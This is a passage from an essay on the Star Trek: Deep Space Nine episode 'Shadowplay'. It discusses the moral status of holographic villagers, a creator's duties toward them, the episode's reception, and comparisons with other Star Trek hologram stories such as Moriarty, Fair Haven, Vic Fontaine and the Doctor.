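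The difficulty extends to every villager when Rurigan dies. Bostrom and Yudkowsky mention a proposal that something can acquire moral status through a suitable relation to a being that has it independently. Rurigan can be that being for Taya while he is alive. After his death, the villagers will still love one another if they can love at all, but Rurigan denied that they can. Odo will still be fond of Taya, but he lives on the other side of the wormhole, and his fondness for her is weak support for the moral status of a whole village. Schwitzgebel and Garza allow that past relationships might count, so perhaps Rurigan's love could still support the moral status of the people he knew, though it would do little for children born years after his death.

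Odo's conclusion therefore holds in these cases only if the villagers have moral status in their own right. If they feel, or if the ability to reason is enough for moral status, the weaver matters as much as Taya does, even after Rurigan dies. Otherwise, switching off the generator after his death wrongs nobody in the valley.

Odo could have admitted that he didn't know which was true and still told Rurigan to stay. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma*, discusses AI systems that might be persons or might fall far short of it. If we treat them as persons, we risk sacrificing real human interests for beings with no interests worth the sacrifice, but if we treat them as things, we risk doing them terrible wrong. He regards this dilemma as catastrophic in general, but in the valley the risks are unequal. Rurigan would give up very little by letting Dax finish the repair, since he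 would spend his last days with the people he loves. If he refuses and is wrong about them, he destroys a village. The argument covers the weaver as well, and it doesn't depend on anybody's affection. It would be less persuasive if the repair were likely to kill Dax, because then an organic person would be risking her life for people who might not feel anything.

### Who should maintain the generator

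If the villagers may have moral status, someone has to look after the machine they depend on, and Rurigan, who created them, is the first candidate. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a robot with a humanlike mind that costs $1,000 to build and $10 a month to maintain. After two years its owner would rather spend the money on a magazine subscription, and says the robot should be grateful for the time it has had. They compare this to a couple who painlessly kill their nine-year-old son so they can afford a boat. They argue that someone who creates such a being takes on a responsibility much like a parent's, and may owe it more than he owes a human stranger. If the creator also controls the being's whole world, they think his position is closer to a god's.

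Rurigan's motives are far better than the robot owner's. He is grieving and close to death, and he believes the village is already lost. His responsibility is similar, though, and his illness makes it more urgent. Bostrom's *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds* (2001) includes the principle that those who create new beings must make fair provision for them. For Rurigan, that would mean arranging for someone to repair the generator when he no longer can, and teaching the villagers everything he knows about it.

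Some of the duty may pass to the visitors. Schwitzgebel and Garza think that people who launch an artificial being, or adopt it from an earlier caretaker, take on burdens like its maker's. Dax restarts the village, and Odo talks its dying founder out of leaving it. They haven't adopted anyone, and asking them to settle in the valley would be too much. But they know that the villagers would struggle to mend the generator themselves, and Dax knows how to do it. They could have promised to come back and inspect it, which would have taken a short trip through the wormhole. Colyus invites them to return someday, but he does so as a friend, and nobody mentions the generator.

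## How was the episode received, and how does it compare with other Star Trek stories about holograms?

Reviewers have generally liked "Shadowplay" but have not ranked it among the best episodes of *Deep Space Nine*. Tim Lynch (1994), in *Lynch's Spoiler Review*, gave it 7.5 out of 10 within two weeks of its first broadcast. DeCandido gave it 8 out of 10 in 2013, and Doux Reviews gave it three out of five in 2016. Epsicokhan was less impressed and called it "light and slight". His score was two and a half out of four, according to TrekToday's episode listing. Jeremy Conrad of the entertainment site IGN praised the episode when the season came out on DVD, according to TrekToday's *DS9 Season 2 Review Round-up* (2003). W.L. Swarts (2011), in *Playing In The Shadows Of Deep Space Nine*, gave it 7.5 out of 10 and could not understand why fans overlook it.

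The most common complaint is that the episode packs in too much. Lynch objected to putting three unconnected plots into one show, and said he would have rated it at least a point higher without Kira's romance with Bareil. Hemenover guessed in 2002 that the writers had three thin stories and were facing a deadline. The A.V. Club's review of "Shadowplay" found no grand theme connecting the plots, but DeCandido saw deception in all three and thought the episode "magnificently constructed".

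The crowding leaves little time for the village. According to The M0vie Blog, Dax and Odo have more or less solved the mystery two-thirds of the way through, so the villagers' meeting, the shutdown, the argument with Rurigan and the reunion share the last third with two other plots. Even so, Mark Oshiro found the main story slow. The A.V. Club's reviewer suggests a reason: Dax and Odo can leave whenever they like, and they stay because they are curious and kind, which is pleasant to watch but creates little drive.

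### Odo, Taya and the speech

Almost every reviewer likes Odo and Taya. Lynch had a lump in his throat when Odo finally changed shape for her, becoming a spinning top, and he admired Noley Thornton for not playing the part cuter than Wolfe had written it. Hemenover thought the plot was "slapped together in desperation", but the spinning top made the whole episode worthwhile for her. She says Odo had previously used his abilities for his job, and here he used them to make someone happy. The Doux Reviews critic enjoyed the friendship but wondered how much of Odo's sweetness was an investigator's way of getting information, and she rolled her eyes at the top.

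Odo's speech to Rurigan divides people more. DeCandido calls it "magnificent" and finds it especially compelling from an "animated puddle of goo" who lives among humanoids. One of his readers, Rancho Unicorno, liked the story but found it cheesy and Rurigan's change of mind unconvincing. That reader has a point, since Rurigan has had decades to consider his view and gives it up in a couple of minutes.

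Hemenover objects that Picard or Janeway, the captains in *The Next Generation* and *Voyager*, could have made the same speech. *Shadowplay (#StarTrek #DS9 Rewatch)*, a blog post on a Seton Hill University site, adds that the speech's optimism would have come more naturally from Dax. Fanbase Press answers both objections well by noting that Odo has grown fond of Taya and wants the generator back on for his own sake, whether or not he would admit it. He has also found a place where he is welcome and where everyone else is as strange as he is. Odo therefore has more to lose than Picard would have had making the same argument.

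The Seton Hill post also remarks that Odo comes close to being "a mouthpiece for fandom" when he defends an illusion, since he speaks for people who love characters they know to be invented. William Benzon makes a similar point at New Savanna. He treats the village as an extreme case of a problem that runs through Star Trek, how to tell fiction from reality, and he thinks the problem concerns emotional commitment as well as knowledge. This reading suits Rurigan, who has lived inside his own creation for decades. It fits Odo less well because he believes that something terrible will happen to Taya if Rurigan walks away, whereas a fan who loves Odo does not believe that cancelling *Deep Space Nine* would kill the character.

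### Did anyone care whether the villagers count?

Several reviewers were glad that the episode did not dwell on the moral question. Epsicokhan thought the premise invited an obvious analysis of what counts as life, and he was relieved that the writers developed a friendship instead. The M0vie Blog found it reassuring that the villagers' standing as people is "such a non-issue to both Dax and Odo". Both reviewers already agree with Odo, though, which makes the episode's light treatment of the question easier to enjoy. Epsicokhan mentions in passing that the holograms are all sentient, and The M0vie Blog says that they love and feel, but Rurigan denies this in the episode.

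Lynch liked the restraint for a different reason. He noticed that Taya is younger than the program Rurigan first ran, and wondered whether that made her an independent life form in every way except the physical. The episode didn't answer outright, but he was satisfied that it raised the question: "that's all I want". The A.V. Club's reviewer suspected that nobody involved had wanted to go much further, and was left with a melancholy picture of the villagers wandering after Rurigan's death until the generator collapses. Oshiro also asked what would happen to them then. Swarts, however, listed heavy-handed treatment of its themes among the episode's faults.

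The reviewer at Doux Reviews felt that Star Trek had already told this story with Moriarty, a hologram in *The Next Generation*, and worried more about Rurigan, who had arguably trapped himself in "a form of mental illness or dependency". She also asked why Dax and Odo did not question him about the Dominion, or at least copy the generator's database before they left.

Readers' comments suggest that the moral question interested some viewers but not others. On Epsicokhan's page, a reader called Moonie wrote in 2014 that the episode deserved at least three stars because she always likes stories about the nature of life. Under DeCandido's column, DanteHopkins praised it for not beating anyone over the head with a profound message. Many of the other early comments there are from readers saying that they do read the biographical note at the end of DeCandido's columns, after he joked that nobody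 does. But readers in the same discussion also raised the sharp practical questions about the generator's upkeep and Rurigan's body. All these comments come from fans who chose to write, so they don't show how common such interest is.

Scholars seem to have paid the episode little attention, and those who write about artificial minds in Star Trek tend to choose other stories. Matthew Leggatt's *Hollow Pursuits* (2025) examines desire, therapy and play in the *Next Generation* episode of that name. *Evil Doctor, Ethical Android* discusses machine conscience through Data, the android officer in *The Next Generation*, and the holographic doctor in *Voyager*. In *The programmable Other* (2026), Peggy Vermeesch, a Jungian counsellor, studies relationships with holograms across forty years of Star Trek. She never mentions "Shadowplay", although one of her main examples is another village whose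 people do not know that they are holograms. This may be because Data and the Doctor each had seven seasons to develop, while the villagers in "Shadowplay" had part of one episode. However, three works are a small sample, and an article on the episode may well exist.

### A village that never finds out

Vermeesch's village is Fair Haven, an old-fashioned Irish town that Tom Paris, a pilot on the starship *Voyager*, creates on the holodeck so the crew can relax. It first appears in the episode "Fair Haven". In "Spirit Folk", which Tor.com's *Voyager* rewatch dates to 23 February 2000, the town starts to malfunction.

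The program normally has perceptual filters that keep the inhabitants from noticing when visitors use advanced technology or change the weather. The filters fail because Paris has left the program running for too long. The townspeople start to notice these things, decide that their visitors are spirits with unholy powers, and revolt. One of them, the publican Michael Sullivan, gets out of the holodeck and meets Captain Janeway on her ship. She tells him that the crew are time travellers who like to visit his town. He and his neighbours accept this and never learn that they are holograms.

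Colyus suspects something like Fair Haven's filters in himself when he guesses that someone programmed the villagers to stay in the valley. He blames a kidnapper and Fair Haven's townspeople blame magic, because both lack the ideas they would need to reach the true explanation. Dax shows the villagers the evidence and asks for their consent to a repair, whereas Janeway gives a holographic man standing on her ship a story that will keep him content.

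Janeway also has a personal reason for wanting Fair Haven to continue. In the earlier episode she is attracted to Sullivan and edits him to suit her, making him taller, better educated and more outspoken. She also deletes his wife, and nobody in Fair Haven reports the woman missing or looks for her. After Sullivan is left heartbroken, Janeway orders the computer to block her own access to his behaviour, which protects him from further changes. He doesn't know about the changes or the protection.

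Vermeesch regrets that the ending of "Spirit Folk" rules out a more equal relationship, since Sullivan remains ignorant of his origins and has no real control over his existence. The villagers in "Shadowplay" learn that they are holograms, but they also lack real control over their existence. They depend on a machine that they can't safely switch off and on a founder who has not told them who he is. In that respect Rurigan is more like Janeway than Dax is, though nothing in the episode suggests that he ever edited his neighbours once the village was running.

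### Moriarty and Vic Fontaine

Some holograms know what they are from the beginning or find out early. A 2018 essay on The M0vie Blog traces the unease about them to McNary, a policeman in a detective program in the first season of *The Next Generation*. As Picard is about to leave, McNary asks whether his world, and his wife and children at home, will still exist afterwards. Picard says he doesn't know. McNary's story ends there, whereas "Shadowplay" turns a similar question into a practical problem to solve.

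SlashFilm's *What Are Photonics?* recounts how Moriarty, a more troublesome hologram, came about in "Elementary, Dear Data" (1988). Data solves the holodeck's Sherlock Holmes mysteries too easily, so his friend Geordi La Forge asks the computer for a worthy opponent. The computer produces a version of Holmes's enemy who realizes he is a hologram and wants to leave. Picard promises to look for a way, then stores him in the computer's memory.

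In "Ship in a Bottle" (1993), Moriarty returns, angry about the delay, and takes control of the ship to force the crew to free him and the woman he loves. The crew tricks him into believing that the couple has left the holodeck to explore the galaxy, but they are inside another simulation, which a small device will keep running for years. The trick resembles the prison in Wolfe's first plot for "Shadowplay", except that Moriarty never suspects it.

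The villagers learn that they are holograms and then agree to a risky repair. Moriarty knows what he is from the start and asks to leave the holodeck, but he ends up in a simulation that others chose for him, believing it is real. In the crew's defence, he had threatened the lives of everyone on board, and nobody then knew how to let a hologram leave the holodeck. Colyus also threatens his visitors, but he lowers his weapon within minutes, and Dax can give the villagers everything they want.

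*Deep Space Nine* returned to the subject in 1998 with Vic Fontaine, a singer in a holosuite version of 1960s Las Vegas. Vic knows that he is a hologram, jokes about it and can switch off his own program. In "It's Only a Paper Moon", Nog, a young officer who lost a leg in the war, moves into Vic's hotel because he can't face life on the station. The program runs around the clock while Nog is there, and Vic enjoys having company and a daily routine. He still eventually tells Nog to leave, and shuts down the program when Nog refuses. Nog recovers and arranges for the program to run permanently so that Vic can have that life.

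Vic and Odo thus give opposite advice to men who have retreated into holographic worlds. Nog is young and has friends and family waiting outside, and when he leaves, Vic loses only some of his running time. Rurigan is dying and has nobody outside the valley, and his departure would end the village. Vic also benefits from being popular. Redshirts Always Die's *The Moral Case Against The Holodeck* (2017) argues that the crews treat him and the Doctor as exceptions simply because they like them. If so, neither crew would treat the friendless weaver well.

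### Two rulings

Data and the Doctor each get a formal hearing. In "The Measure of a Man" (1989), the scientist Bruce Maddox wants to take Data apart to learn how to build more androids. Data refuses and tries to resign, and a Starfleet legal officer, Phillipa Louvois, must decide whether he is Starfleet's property. She orders Data's friend William Riker to argue against him, and Riker briefly switches Data off in the courtroom, just as the villagers are switched off during the repair. Picard answers that building thousands of Datas as property would amount to slavery. Louvois rules that Data is free to choose, and admits that she does not know whether he has a soul.

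In "Author, Author" (2001), the Doctor, *Voyager*'s holographic physician, writes an interactive novel called *Photons Be Free*. According to Tor.com, he wants to draw attention to the mistreatment of his fellow holograms, but his crewmates are more concerned about how he has portrayed them. Paris replaces the novel with one of his own, in which the Doctor is a sleazy man with a combover. When a publisher releases the original without permission, the dispute is over whether a hologram has any rights to his work.

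In the Voyager episode "Author, Author", an arbitrator declines to decide whether the Doctor, a hologram, is a person, but extends the legal meaning of "artist" to cover him, which gives him control of his book. SlashFilm says the episode settled the issue of hologram rights, but the ruling is much narrower than that. In the last scene, holograms of the same model are still working in a mine.

Data wins the more valuable right, because he can refuse to let anyone take him apart. A right to one's own novel would not have protected him from Maddox, or Taya from a failing generator. Still, in both cases an official protects a being without first deciding what it is. Odo could have used a similar argument from uncertainty on Rurigan.

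Unlike the villagers, Data and the Doctor are also present for the decisions about them and can speak for themselves. Each also has colleagues who know him well. Odo and Rurigan settle the villagers' future while the villagers are switched off. Odo does his best for them, but he has known them for two days, and nobody asked Colyus or Taya what they would want him to say.

The Doctor had not always had that chance either. In "Latent Image" (1999), as Vermeesch recounts, he can save only one of two equally injured patients and chooses the one he is closer to. The choice causes a conflict in his program that disables him, so Janeway has his memories of the event erased. He discovers the gap eighteen months later. Janeway eventually restores the memories, although they make him ill again. Unlike Sullivan, he learns the truth and has help living with it, as the crew take turns sitting with him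 while he works through the memories.

### Barclay and "Oasis"

Other stories focus on the organic person who enters the simulation. "Hollow Pursuits" (1990) introduces Reginald Barclay, a nervous engineer who escapes to the holodeck, where obedient copies of his crewmates admire him or lose fights to him. He tells La Forge that the people he has created are more real to him than anyone outside. Rurigan might once have said the same, but "Hollow Pursuits" treats Barclay's attachment as a problem for a counsellor, and he recovers by deleting nearly all of his programs. Nobody asks what the copies want, though there is less reason to ask about these shallow caricatures than about the villagers, who have spent decades raising children and getting to know one another.

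Doux Reviews takes a similar view of Rurigan when it speaks of dependency, and the *Star Trek: Enterprise* episode "Oasis" (2002) treats its own lonely old man in much the same way. "Oasis" resembles "Shadowplay" so closely that The M0vie Blog says *Enterprise* borrowed the plot. The old man in "Oasis" is played by René Auberjonois, who played Odo in "Shadowplay" and, in that role, persuaded Rurigan not to abandon his holograms. This annoyed several of DeCandido's readers.

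Auberjonois's character, Ezral, lives with his daughter, Liana, on a wrecked spaceship. He has replaced the rest of the crew, who died long ago, with holograms so that she will not grow up alone. He deceives only the visitors, letting them believe they have found a community of survivors. When they discover the truth, they urge him to think of Liana and take her home, and he accepts their help to repair the ship.

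"Oasis" keeps the twist of "Shadowplay", but the child at its centre is organic, and it drops the question that Lynch had been so pleased to hear. In "Shadowplay", Odo has to show that Taya matters even though she is a hologram. Nobody in "Oasis" doubts that Liana matters, so the visitors can argue that the simulation is bad for her without considering what it might be like for the holograms.

### A planet of holograms

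*Star Trek: Starfleet Academy*, which began in 2026, takes place about eight hundred years after the other stories. By then, according to Vermeesch, the Federation (the union of planets that Starfleet serves) recognizes holographic beings, or photonics, as sentient and gives them the same rights as organic ones. One of the cadets, Series Acclimation Mil, or Sam, comes from Kasq, a world of photonics. She looks about seventeen but is only a few months old, and her people have sent her to find out whether it is safe to deal with organics.

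They have reason to be careful, because organics made the first photonics on Kasq and regarded them as slaves, according to TrekNews's review of the episode "Series Acclimation Mil" (2026). TrekNews reports that these makers "left" (its quotation marks), while Vermeesch writes that they died out. Either way, the photonics built a society without them. Rurigan's village would have to do roughly the same after his death, though Kasq's people evidently know how to keep themselves running.

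Sam is at risk even though other holograms govern her. In "The Life of the Stars", the violent death of a friend damages her mind. According to The Film Gordon's recap, her makers say the damage is beyond repair and propose to terminate her. Nahla Ake, the head of the Academy, suggests that Sam needs a childhood. The Doctor, who is still running after eight centuries, has kept his distance from Sam because she reminds him of a holographic daughter he lost, but he now agrees to be her parent. SlashFilm's *Sam's New Memories Explained* describes how her makers restart her as a baby so that he can raise her to age seventeen.

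Sam thus receives late, as a treatment, the loving upbringing that Taya had from the start. Taya copes better with her mother's disappearance and her own vanishing arm than Sam does with her first great shock. The parallel may not be deliberate. TrekNews's review of the earlier *Starfleet Academy* episode lists many references to *Deep Space Nine* but mentions none to Rurigan's village. But one of Sam's teachers turns out to be a later host of Dax, the long-lived creature that Jadzia carried when she repaired the generator.
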